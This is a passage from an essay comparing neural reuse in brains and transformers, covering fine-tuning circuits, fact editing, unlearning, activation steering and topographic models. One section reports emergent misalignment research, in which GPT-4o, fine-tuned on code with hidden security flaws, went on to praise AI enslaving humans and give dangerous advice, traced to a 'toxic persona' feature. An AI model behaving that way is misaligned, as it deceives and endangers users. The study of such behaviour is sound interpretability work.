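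Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2024) tested how well Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, could keep track of which object is in which box in a short description. It answered 66% of the prompts correctly. Goat, a version of Llama-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on arithmetic, answered 82% correctly, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

Prakash and colleagues found the circuit for this task in Llama and ran the same components in Goat, with the rest of the network neutralised. The circuit alone scored 73%, better than the whole of Llama, so fine-tuning had strengthened an existing circuit instead of building a new one. When they pasted activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama, they traced much of the improvement to better handling of information about the correct box's position. But the circuit accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat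 gained. The other 9 must depend on components outside it, so the evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the circuit is better than the evidence that it added nothing else.

In both of these studies, the network kept doing something it could already do, whereas Jake Ward and colleagues (2025) studied a behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. Reasoning models often backtrack, stopping partway through a solution to reconsider an earlier step. Ward and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from it. They ran the original model on the reasoning model's text and worked out how its activations just before a backtrack differed from those elsewhere.

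Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the original model did not. So the original model already represented something relevant, and fine-tuning connected it to backtracking. The direction explains only part of the behaviour, and Ward and colleagues suspect that several other directions contribute. They ruled out the simplest explanation, that the direction just makes words such as "wait" more likely. It is unclear what the direction did before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether it kept the same working and gained a new use or whether its role in the network also changed.

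### Narrow training and an existing persona

Emergent misalignment is a striking case of a network drawing on something it learned earlier. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model then sometimes praised AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a class, so the code alone did not cause it.

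Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They compared how active its features were before and after fine-tuning, and tested those that had changed most. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. Shi and colleagues give their stronger grades of evidence about a feature only to interventions of this kind.

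The method makes reuse look more likely. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the model as it was before fine-tuning, so the autoencoder's features would not have included a wholly new direction created by fine-tuning. The experiment does show that an existing feature was enough to produce the behaviour in a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad code.

There is also evidence of a consistent location across fine-tuned models. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction for misalignment in one fine-tuned model. Removing it from models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets greatly reduced their misaligned answers too, which suggests that the data sets did not each teach a separate form of bad behaviour. These models all started from the same network, much as different people start from a similar arrangement of cortex.

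Training on insecure code strengthens a general feature, plausibly because one change to an existing persona fits all 6,000 examples, so training reaches it before a narrower rule about code. This resembles Dehaene and Cohen's neuronal niche, in which a new skill takes over the nearest suitable circuit.

### What stays, what gives way and what sets the limits

| Case | What stays | What gives way | What constrains the new behaviour |
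|---|---|---|---|
| Child learning to read | Responses to faces, houses and tools | Some preference for limbs, over years | Detailed central vision and links to language areas |
| Image network learning words | Photograph categories, which it keeps practising | Some units' general role | Connections to the word outputs |
| Small transformer fine-tuned on a new task | The old ability | The old ability's control over the output | Operations the network already performs |
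| Language model fine-tuned on insecure code | The ability to answer helpfully | The usual persona's control over some answers | Personas learned from ordinary text |

The networks in the last two rows keep an ability but lose control over it. Wang and colleagues restored their misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples, much as Jain and colleagues revived a skill that seemed lost. In the children, the tissue's preference seems to change, and it isn't known whether the old preference can return as easily.

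Practice is one likely reason that some old abilities survive new learning and others weaken. Children still see faces every day while they learn to read, and Hannagan's network kept training on photographs, so both kept using their older abilities. Fine-tuning on a narrow data set usually includes no such practice. Limbs are an informative case for whether survival depends mainly on practice, because Nordt and colleagues suggest that hands and gestures matter less to children as they grow up.

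Researchers could adapt Jain's relearning test to people by scanning adults while they learn a sign language, which makes hands important again. If a preference for hands returned quickly in tissue that had switched to preferring words, the old function would have been suppressed rather than erased. The test would need a second group learning something equally difficult that doesn't involve hands. It would also need childhood scans of the same people to show which tissue had once preferred limbs.

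## What else changes when a shared part is altered?

Anderson contrasts a hi-fi made of separate units with a boom-box whose radio and tape player share chips. The hi-fi's functions are separately modifiable, meaning that its owner can change one without changing the others. If brains and networks reuse their parts, as the boom-box does, changing one function should often change another.

Functions that share a part can still change separately. Suppose the radio's volume is *a* × *s* and the tape player's is *b* × *s*, where *s* is the setting of a shared chip. Doubling *s* doubles both volumes. Doubling *a* changes only the radio, and so does doubling *s* while halving *b*. Altering a shared part therefore causes side effects when everything else is left alone, which is roughly what happens with a lesion, an electrode or a simple edit. Changing one function without the other even once shows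 that they are separable, so repeated failures to do this show only that the tools used couldn't separate them.

Side effects can also occur without reuse. A polysemantic neuron may carry two unrelated features, the intervention may reach neighbouring parts, or the change may disrupt later parts that rely on the altered one. More precise targeting should reduce these side effects, but not those that arise because two functions depend on the same operation.

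### One site, several symptoms

Anderson supports his comparison with experiments in which language and movement affect each other. In one, people moved a hand towards or away from their body to indicate whether a sentence made sense. They took longer when the sentence described movement in the other direction, even if the movement was abstract, as in "he sold his house to you". But when 18 laboratories repeated a version of the experiment for a study published in 2022, none found a reliable effect, and the average effect was close to zero. Anderson also cites a finding that children's reading comprehension improves when they handle objects, but that could be because they pay closer attention.

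Interfering with brain tissue is a stronger test. When Roux and colleagues stimulated one site in the left angular gyrus, they disturbed both calculation and awareness of the fingers. Damage in that area can cause the same two problems along with difficulty writing and telling left from right, which together are called Gerstmann syndrome. The syndrome may not reflect damage to a shared circuit. According to a summary in NEJM, researchers scanned five healthy people doing tasks that used the four abilities and found no patch of cortex in the left inferior parietal lobe that all the tasks activated. The nerve fibres from all the active regions did converge beneath the cortex, so a small lesion there could impair all four abilities even if they have no circuit in common. The neurologist Caronna therefore classes the syndrome as a disconnection. One patient developed it after a small stroke that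 damaged tissue beneath the angular gyrus and spared the cortex.

Cutting a bundle of cables in a boom-box would likewise silence both the radio and the tape player even if they shared no chip. The scans covered only five people, so they don't rule out a shared circuit. Roux's electrode also stimulated the cortex, though its current may have reached the fibres below.

In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, surgeons often place an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Rapid pulses there relieve tremor, stiffness and slowness, but some patients also become depressed, elated or impulsive. Michael Frank and colleagues (2007) had patients choose between options they had learned to rate as good or bad. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good, but patients didn't when their stimulators were on. One explanation is that the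 nucleus holds back a response until the person has settled on one, and that movement and choice both depend on this single operation.

Imprecise targeting could also explain some of these effects, because the nucleus has neighbouring zones connected to circuits for movement, thought and emotion. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a woman who became acutely depressed when doctors stimulated a different structure, the substantia nigra, 2 millimetres below the site where stimulation relieved her symptoms. Medication also makes the effects harder to interpret, because doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, and those drugs can themselves cause compulsive gambling.

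Zebra finches' song suffered more from brief silencing of a brain region called Nif than from permanent damage to it. Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) traced this to HVC, a region that receives input from Nif and controls song. Suddenly silencing Nif also disturbed HVC, but after a lesion to Nif, HVC's activity returned to normal over the same few days as the song. In rats, silencing the motor cortex similarly disrupted learned movements that recovered after its permanent removal. Hu and colleagues apply this finding to artificial neural networks, where the rest of the system also responds to an intervention. Other components can compensate for the altered one, which is called self-repair and can hide its contribution, or they can be disturbed by the change, which can exaggerate it.

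### Editing facts and unlearning

An editing method changes a network's weights so that the network gives a new answer to a factual question, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edit should also change related answers, so that the network says the tower is in Italy. An edit counts as damaging when it changes unrelated facts or general abilities.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used their editing method, MEMIT, to change 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. About 99% of the edits succeeded, but accuracy on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from about 84% to 74%. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that editing thousands of facts at once with MEMIT or a later method, AlphaEdit, substantially impaired mathematical reasoning, sentiment analysis and judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Models edited with the study's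 own method retained nearly all of these abilities after 10,000 edits.

Protecting important weights also helps preserve a model's other abilities during editing. *FisherEdit* (2026) estimates how much each weight matters to the network's existing behaviour and penalises changes to the important ones. The edited model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, an increase of 2.6%. A perplexity of 11 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose more with the competing methods. Two of them, including AlphaEdit, also lost accuracy on tests of programming and difficult questions, while FisherEdit stayed stable on all six general tests.

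Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or a concept altogether. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues changed the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters to remove hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the hazardous biology fell from about 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from about 58% to 57%, but the losses were larger in adjacent subjects, such as ordinary virology.

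Removing a concept from an image generator can damage the images because of the method used. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Cassano and colleagues erased concepts by pushing the matching sparse autoencoder features to negative values. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting images contained visible artifacts, compared with 1% to 2% from the unmodified generators, and weaker pushes left some of the concept in place. Many of the altered activations had sizes that the generators don't normally produce. Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to find the affected patches of the image, and replaced those patches. With one erasure method, this reduced the share of images with artifacts from 57% to 16.3%. The features had located the concept well, so much of the damage came from the push and not from any function that the concept shared with the rest of the image.

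### Steering

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each direction was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and for answers that showed its opposite. Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three general tests by more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then kept that strength fixed and measured the results on new questions.

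The steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. On the new questions, 40 of 55 interventions chosen under the 3-point limit still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, but only 9 of 24 did under the 1-point limit. The limits applied only to what the three tests measured. With the interventions chosen under the 3-point limit, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.63% and accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell by 10.24 points. Each model answered 64 arithmetic problems per condition, so the drop amounts to six or seven correct answers. It was statistically reliable in 14 of the 56 conditions.

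Even the target behaviour was harder to control than it seemed. When the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers, steering towards hallucination and away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Steering with learned features can do more harm. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a small experiment that strengthened three candidate reasoning features, one at a time, in a 12-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. None of the three improved the model's score on a mathematics competition either.

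*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared feature steering with asking for the behaviour in the prompt, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Steering produced strong emotional and creative styles but severely reduced accuracy on MMLU. A combined approach brought the smaller model's accuracy back to about 51% for two of the behaviours, still far below prompting alone. Since the model can adopt these styles when prompted without losing its knowledge, style and knowledge are separately modifiable, even though this steering method changes both.

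Some steering does less damage to a model's other abilities. *YaPO* (2026) trained steering directions to adapt a model to different cultures, and the model's MMLU score stayed close to its unsteered score. The other steering methods it tested also did little damage to that score. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a method that keeps over 95% of the steering effect while losing less than 10% of general performance. To avoid disrupting attention, the method limits how the added direction interacts with the attention keys, which help determine which tokens a head reads from.

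The most direct test of separate modifiability is to change each behaviour in turn and measure all the others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) did this for 67 behaviours in three models, producing a table for each model with a row for every steered behaviour and a column for every measured one. If each behaviour could be changed separately, only the 67 entries on the diagonal would differ from zero. Steering one behaviour often changed many others. The researchers could predict whether a side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour by calculating how the added direction would pass through the network, but the size of the effect depended mainly on which behaviour was being measured.

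Raj found a similar split. Behaviours whose directions pointed the same way tended to rise and fall together, though the correlation was weak (0.29). How closely two directions lined up, ignoring sign, was almost unrelated to the size of the effect (0.04). Overlap between directions therefore only partly explains side effects.

### Do finer targets do less damage?

If side effects came only from imprecise tools, they should shrink when researchers alter features instead of whole neurons. The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), which Shi and colleagues describe. Marks's team trained a classifier to infer people's professions from text, using examples in which gender always predicted profession, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then read descriptions of the sparse autoencoder features that the classifier used and removed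 the features unrelated to profession. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on its worst-performing group, measured on data where gender no longer predicted profession.

| Edit | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Randomly chosen features | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Features chosen by a person | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Features chosen using the balanced data | 62.9% | 56.7% |
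| Neurons chosen using the balanced data | 41.5% | 5.6% |

Removing features worked better than removing neurons in both models, and removing neurons made the larger model perform worse than it did with no edit. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the researchers set features to zero but neurons to their average. Retraining the classifier's final layer on the human-edited activations raised accuracy further, to 89.0% and 92.9%. Like adjusting *b* after changing *s*, retraining lets the rest of the system adapt to the edit.

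Features still overlap, so steering one also shifts the readings of others. Suppose two features normally have a strength of 10 and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.05. Adding one at normal strength shifts the reading of the other by 0.5, which may not affect later layers. Adding it at ten times that strength shifts the other by 5, half its usual value. This would help explain why *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that stronger steering generally had larger unintended effects.

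Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each feature changed the output across contexts and how many later features it disturbed. Properties that researchers can calculate before steering, such as how many other features point in similar directions, predicted both measures to some extent. In a new test, features selected using these properties had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer later features in GPT-2 Small. In the other three models, the benefit was reliable on only one of the two measures. The best predictor also differed between models.

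Close neighbours may also strengthen the intended effect of steering. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a feature with many close neighbours needs less steering to change behaviour than an isolated one when the neighbours support the same behaviour, because steering the feature also activates them.

Interventions on weights are not reliably worse than interventions on features, even though each weight helps process many inputs. When Eoin Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge using sparse autoencoder features, changing single features made a model fail some of the questions with little effect on other subjects. But removing several topics at once caused side effects at least as large as those of Li and colleagues' method, which changes the weights. In *Don't Lose Focus*, by contrast, steering worked much better than LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning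 a small set of added weights, and general performance under LoRA fell steadily as the training data grew. The effects of narrow fine-tuning can spread much further, as they did in the models trained on insecure code.

The method of intervention seems to matter more than the size of its target. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that methods trained to steer tended to have better trade-offs than untrained ones. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives similar evidence. It scored methods from 0 to 2 on whether the model's text contained a requested concept, remained fluent and followed the instructions. Prompting scored 0.894, a small trained intervention on the activations 0.543, the average-difference method that Raj used 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Shi and colleagues note that features came close to a fine-tuned reference in a later study that chose them with labelled examples,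 so poor selection explains some of their low AxBench score. AxBench doesn't test for unwanted concepts, so its scores can't show which method is the most selective.

Models of brain recordings provide a better candidate for genuinely entangled functions. In 2026, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues suppressed sets of features related to a patient's age or to signs of disease, and compared the results with suppressing random features. They could change some clinical concepts separately, but in some cases they could not suppress either age or disease without suppressing the other. The two may share a feature because one operation serves both, or because older people more often have abnormal recordings.

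### What a fair test needs

Whether researchers find a side effect depends on what they measure. Raj's interventions passed three general tests and still impaired arithmetic, so some tests should play no part in choosing the intervention. Most studies of edited facts check a list of facts with a known logical link to the edit. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) instead starts from everything the model already answers correctly and looks for the facts that the update corrupts. Averages can also hide serious damage to a few cases, so *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested the worst-affected protected behaviours separately. Its main steering direction failed that part of the audit.

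Random directions are a common control but an easy one to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 (1/√4,096) with any given direction, so it will rarely overlap much with the target. Luo and colleagues found this same narrow, nearly perpendicular spread. A stricter control builds a direction from the same examples but randomly swaps which answer in each pair is labelled as showing the behaviour.

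This control can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the activation difference is identical in four pairs, and the shuffle reverses one of them. The average is then half the original difference, and rescaling it to the original length recovers the original direction. In Luo and colleagues' audit, 25.3% of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and every shuffled direction whose effect exceeded the real one's average effect had a similarity above 0.80. A shuffled direction that works as well as the real one may therefore be nearly the same direction.

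Raj added a control for general disruption. For each intervention, Raj adjusted random directions until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. These random directions barely changed the target behaviour, so general disruption doesn't explain the real directions' effect on it.

The same kind of control can also test whether the damage is specific. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) suppressed three related features, which made the model leave placeholders in 7 of 72 outputs. Suppressing an unrelated set equally hard produced no placeholders but made 54.2% of outputs degenerate, compared with 4.2% for the related set. A large loss of quality can therefore come from pushing the network hard, even when the features are unrelated to the target. Experimenters who stimulated face areas used a similar control, stimulating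 nearby tissue that was not selective for faces.

Methods should also be compared at strengths where they have equal effects on the target behaviour. Suppose method A raises a behaviour by 10 points and lowers general accuracy by 2, while method B raises it by 20 and lowers accuracy by 5. B could still do less harm than A for the same effect. If B's effect on the behaviour is proportional to its strength and its damage grows with the square of its strength, then at half strength it raises the behaviour by 10 points and lowers accuracy by only 1.25. Testing each method at a single strength would miss this, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* plots the target effect against side effects across a range of strengths. Duan instead divides the number of disturbed features by the size of the change in the output, and compares groups of features with similar expected effects. That change includes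 every shift in the model's predictions, wanted or not, so a feature could score well by changing the output a lot in the wrong way.

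## Where does the comparison between brains and transformers break down?

Brains and transformers both have parts that serve several purposes, but they differ in ways that stop some conclusions about one from applying to the other. Which differences matter depends on the conclusion. For example, the length of nerve fibres matters to an argument about where functions are located, but not to one about what a lesion can reveal.

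### One working, or nothing in common

Polysemantic neurons don't necessarily support Anderson's theory of neural reuse. His theory requires a single underlying operation behind the many uses, and a neuron that fires for both Korean text and academic citations may not have one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats "mixed selectivity" as the neuroscientists' name for polysemanticity. Equating the two, and counting both as neural reuse, would make every polysemantic neuron evidence for Anderson's theory, whether or not it performs a single operation.

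In 2010, Anderson distinguished reuse from parallel distributed processing, an approach from the 1980s that models the mind as a network of many simple units. Supporters of either view could accept a 1990 statement by the neurologist Marsel Mesulam, which Anderson quotes, that each behaviour involves several brain sites and each site contributes to several behaviours. But in the distributed models, only large groups of units do any computing worth describing, so "there are no local workings".

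Anderson argues that distributed models don't naturally explain why recent abilities draw on widely scattered brain regions, or why reading uses much the same region in people from different cultures. Both findings suggest that small circuits have lasting properties of their own. A standard transformer can't provide this kind of evidence, because a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. Researchers have to test what each component does directly, and the results vary by component. Induction heads come close to Anderson's picture, since they perform one describable operation on any kind of text. Polysemantic neurons look more like the units of a distributed model. Reuse among attention heads is therefore weak evidence about neurons, even in the same network.

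### A region has room for many specialists

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so each of the 998 regions in Anderson's finer map has about 16 million, around 70 times the number of MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. A region that size could contain a separate million neurons for each of ten kinds of task, so having many uses doesn't make it comparable to a polysemantic neuron.

The same gap between levels appears inside language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, reasoning about people and reasoning about physical objects, which rely on largely different brain networks in humans. Each task used pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored every MLP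 neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron, then kept the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each task.

Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their important neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Yet the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so counting layers, as Anderson counted regions, would have shown heavy sharing. The overlap between neurons is still greater than the 0.1% at most expected for two random sets of this size, though part of the excess comes from their concentration in the same layers.

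Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the other prompt in each pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains. The separation was clearest for language (20.4% in the same domain against less than 0.5% in others) and weakest for physical and social reasoning (7.9% against 2.0% for social reasoning).

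### Adding distance to a transformer

Long connections in the brain take up space and energy, and neighbouring patches of cortex tend to respond to similar things. A standard transformer has no comparable spatial layout, and a layer can pass information through the residual stream to a distant layer as easily as to the next one. Anderson argued that language draws on scattered brain regions because it is recent and assembled from older parts, but scattered components in a transformer don't support the same conclusion about an ability. Transformers also have no equivalent of a stroke, which can damage brain areas simply because they are next to each other.

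Topographic language models add distance. *Topoformer* (2025) does so by limiting some connections inside the attention layer to nearby units on a grid. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, kept all the connections and added a penalty to the training of a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. They gave each of a layer's 784 outputs a place on a 28 × 28 grid. These outputs are not neurons in the strict sense of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which reserves the word for MLP activations just after the non-linear function. The penalty for each layer is

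spatial loss = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists how strongly each pair of units is correlated in activity, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them.

Suppose units A, B and C sit in a row, so d is 1 for each neighbouring pair and 0.5 for the end pair. If r is 0.8 for each neighbouring pair and 0.3 for the end pair, r and d are perfectly correlated and the loss is 0. If A and B swap places, r is 0.8 and 0.3 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.8 for the end pair. The correlation between r and d falls to −0.5, and the loss rises to 0.75. The units still compute the same things, so the increase comes only from their arrangement. TopoLM fixes the units' positions, so training can lower this loss only by changing what the units compute.

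Rathi and colleagues tested whether units that prefer verbs and units that prefer nouns formed clusters, as they do in brain scans. The table shows a clustering score that runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neighbours have similar preferences.

| | Same model without the penalty | TopoLM | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.11 | 0.48 | not measured |
| After blurring, as in fMRI | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

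Blurring alone raised the ordinary model from 0.11 to 0.60, so the scanner could also produce much of the clustering in a brain scan. The fair comparison is between TopoLM's 0.81 and 0.60, a smaller but still real gap. A second result is harder to attribute to blurring. An imaging study had found separate responses to verbs and nouns for concrete words but not for abstract ones. TopoLM's units clustered much more for concrete words (0.80) than for abstract ones (0.23), while the ordinary model showed no such difference.

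Rathi and colleagues report that the penalty barely reduces performance. TopoLM scored 0.71 on a test of grammar, against 0.76 for a model without the penalty, and 0.68 against 0.65 on a set of language tasks. But its loss on next-word prediction, the task it was trained for, was 3.075 against 2.966, which makes its perplexity about 12% higher. *TopoNets* (2025) instead penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring units, and reports better performance than earlier topographic models.

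If wiring costs caused brains to have selective neurons, adding such costs to a network might make its neurons less polysemantic. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested this in vision transformers with the TopoNets penalty. For each category of image, they found the 16 most active units and pasted those units' activations into runs on other images. In ordinary networks, this changed the scores 1.68 times as much as pasting 16 random units did, and under the strongest penalty it changed them 2.79 times as much. The selectivity of individual units rose only from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1.

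The penalty thus appears to have concentrated the effect in fewer units without making each unit more specialised. The evidence that it created local circuits is less clear. Ranka and colleagues chose the units by activity, not position, and the chosen units were on average 9.9 grid steps apart, compared with 10.6 for random ones. Their 60 measurements per setting came from only three training runs, and when they compared the runs, the difference was not significant (p = .082).

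TopoLM has a separate map for each layer, so simulated damage or current can't spread between layers as it would in tissue. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead places units from a vision encoder, an audio encoder and a language module on one shared sheet. Researchers could use such a model to test whether damage to one patch impairs unrelated abilities that sit next to each other on the sheet.

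### Learning in sequence and learning together

Evolution has to add abilities to animals that already work. Carruthers argued for separately modifiable systems partly by citing Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers. One tries to assemble each watch in one go and must start over after every interruption, while the other builds small sub-assemblies and combines them. Anderson replied that the story better explains how a complex system first arises than how it later develops, because a new function can come from combining existing parts in a new way.

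Both sides assume that some functions came before others. Pretraining, however, has one objective, predicting the next token, and mixes grammar, arithmetic and French from the start. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that earlier networks typically learned one task from data labelled for it, whereas transformers learn a wide range of tasks from this single objective. So we can't assume that a head shared by two tasks had an original purpose before training redeployed it.

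Abilities still appear in some order. Trott cites evidence that several specialised circuits begin to form after about 2 to 10 billion tokens, or 1% to 3% of the way through training for the Pythia models. Induction heads also depend on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. Researchers could use saved copies of a network from different points in training to test a version of Anderson's prediction that older parts have more uses.

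But a positive result would be ambiguous. An operation that many tasks need lowers the loss on a lot of text, so training strongly favors learning it early. Its many uses would then explain why it formed early, rather than the reverse. Fine-tuning is closer to evolution in this respect, since the new skill arrives after the old ones.

### Separate times and separate positions

Anderson expects little interference between the uses of a circuit because an animal seldom needs them at the same moment. Chemical signals also help nervous systems switch between uses. In 1990, Patsy Dickinson, Carol Mecsas and Eve Marder reported that a single peptide could merge two separate rhythms in the lobster's stomach nervous system by strengthening the connections between their circuits. In the worm *C. elegans*, the gene that determines whether the ASH neurons work with RMG encodes a receptor for such a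 chemical signal.

A transformer avoids some interference in a way no brain can. When it processes 1,000 tokens, each head applies the same weights at all 1,000 positions, and each position has its own vector in the residual stream, so uses of a head at different positions don't compete for it. In this respect, a transformer is like the software in Anderson's comparison, which can copy a component whenever it needs one.

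An attention head has only one set of attention weights at each position, so its uses can compete there. If two uses require it to read from different words, it has to divide its attention, and each word's contribution might fall by half. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which can require deduction, guesses about motives and reasoning about a bullet's path at the same time. They argue that this creates pressure to keep different kinds of reasoning in different neurons, because mixed codes would interfere with each other and learning about one domain would disturb another.

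An instruction in the prompt can do part of what a chemical signal does, because it changes which heads influence each other. But the instruction enters as input alongside the text it applies to and leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas a peptide changes how the neurons and synapses themselves behave.

### What complete access changes

Researchers can reach every part of an artificial network and repeat a run exactly, so they avoid several old problems in neuroscience, such as aligning different people's brains, separating a weak response from noise, or keeping a current from reaching neighbouring tissue. Han and colleagues add that researchers can follow information from one group of artificial neurons to another, which in people requires finer resolution in space and time than imaging usually provides.

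Full access to a system isn't enough to explain how it works, however. Keller and Eisenmann note that we know a language model's hardware, algorithm and training objective, yet can't predict its abilities from them. Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to their simulated games chip, but disabling its transistors suggested the wrong functions for them.

Exact repeatability can also make results look more general than they are. Running the same prompt twice through a network gives the same activations, so results vary only with the choice of prompts and networks. Testing a thousand prompts in one network is like running a thousand trials with one monkey. It can show precisely how that network behaves, but finding out whether others behave the same way requires more training runs.

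### What neuroscience can teach interpretability

Some researchers think that the methods and cautions of neuroscience apply to artificial networks, whether or not these work like brains. Hu and colleagues argue that research on image networks has repeated the history of neuroscience. Both fields began by studying single units that responded to recognisable things, then found that this selectivity was not enough to explain the computation. In 2024, Martina Vilas and colleagues drew on cognitive neuroscience to develop a framework for explaining what happens inside AI systems.

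This position requires only that researchers in both fields are prone to the same mistakes. It gains support whenever a caution from neuroscience changes a conclusion about a network, as when the discovery of self-repair changed conclusions drawn from single ablations. Hu and colleagues require more evidence for inferences from networks to brains. They treat a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the brain, to be confirmed by independent evidence such as behavioural experiments or interventions on the brain itself.

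Other researchers expect brains and networks to share principles. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that the ability to compress many features into fewer neurons may help explain why both are so successful. Rathi and colleagues propose that a single preference for smooth maps organises both visual and language cortex. Han and colleagues see specialisation as the shared principle and compare it to echolocation, which bats and whales evolved separately and which biologists therefore regard as a good solution to a common problem. Nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons, so specialisation can arise without the brain's need to save energy. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests that the finer divisions come with the ability to reason.

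The comparison with echolocation is imperfect because language models learn from text that people wrote, whereas bats and whales evolved echolocation independently. People tend to write about arithmetic and about hurt feelings in different places, so a network could acquire human divisions from its training data. Han and colleagues controlled for how similar the prompts were in meaning, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. They also assigned many tasks to brain networks by judgement, because nobody had scanned people doing them. A stronger test, which they suggest themselves, would be to use the overlap between neurons in a model to predict which brain network a new task will engage, and then scan people doing it.

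The claim about compression is harder to test. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that a single neuron is enough to show polysemanticity, whereas showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features than neurons. Recordings from a living cortex sample only a tiny share of its neurons, so finding a cell with several unrelated preferences would not establish superposition.

The most sceptical researchers doubt that similar results reflect similar mechanisms. A 2026 preprint by Alish Dipani and Apurva Ratan Murty reports that category selectivity in the human brain is distinct from that in artificial networks. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, are open to using such networks as models of the mind, but argue that matching human behaviour isn't enough. For example, language models show some of the effects that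 psychologists attribute to a mental number line, such as more difficulty comparing numbers that are close together. People may show these effects because they reuse a circuit for shifting attention through space. A model trained on text has no visual space to attend to, so it may well produce them in another way.

Failures can be just as ambiguous. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could work out that the label would mislead the person, but made the same prediction when the bag was transparent. A later study fixed many errors of this kind by spelling out what a transparent bag implies, so the models may have lacked a fact about bags rather than the ability to reason about beliefs.

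Shah and colleagues would be more convinced by studies that specify in advance how a model's output corresponds to a human measurement, use cases on which rival theories disagree, and compare models that differ in a known way. The comparison between TopoLM and the same model without the penalty meets the last condition. Researchers could make a similar comparison for neural reuse by training networks with penalties of different strengths and counting how many tasks each component serves. If brains reuse circuits partly to save wiring, that number should change with the penalty.
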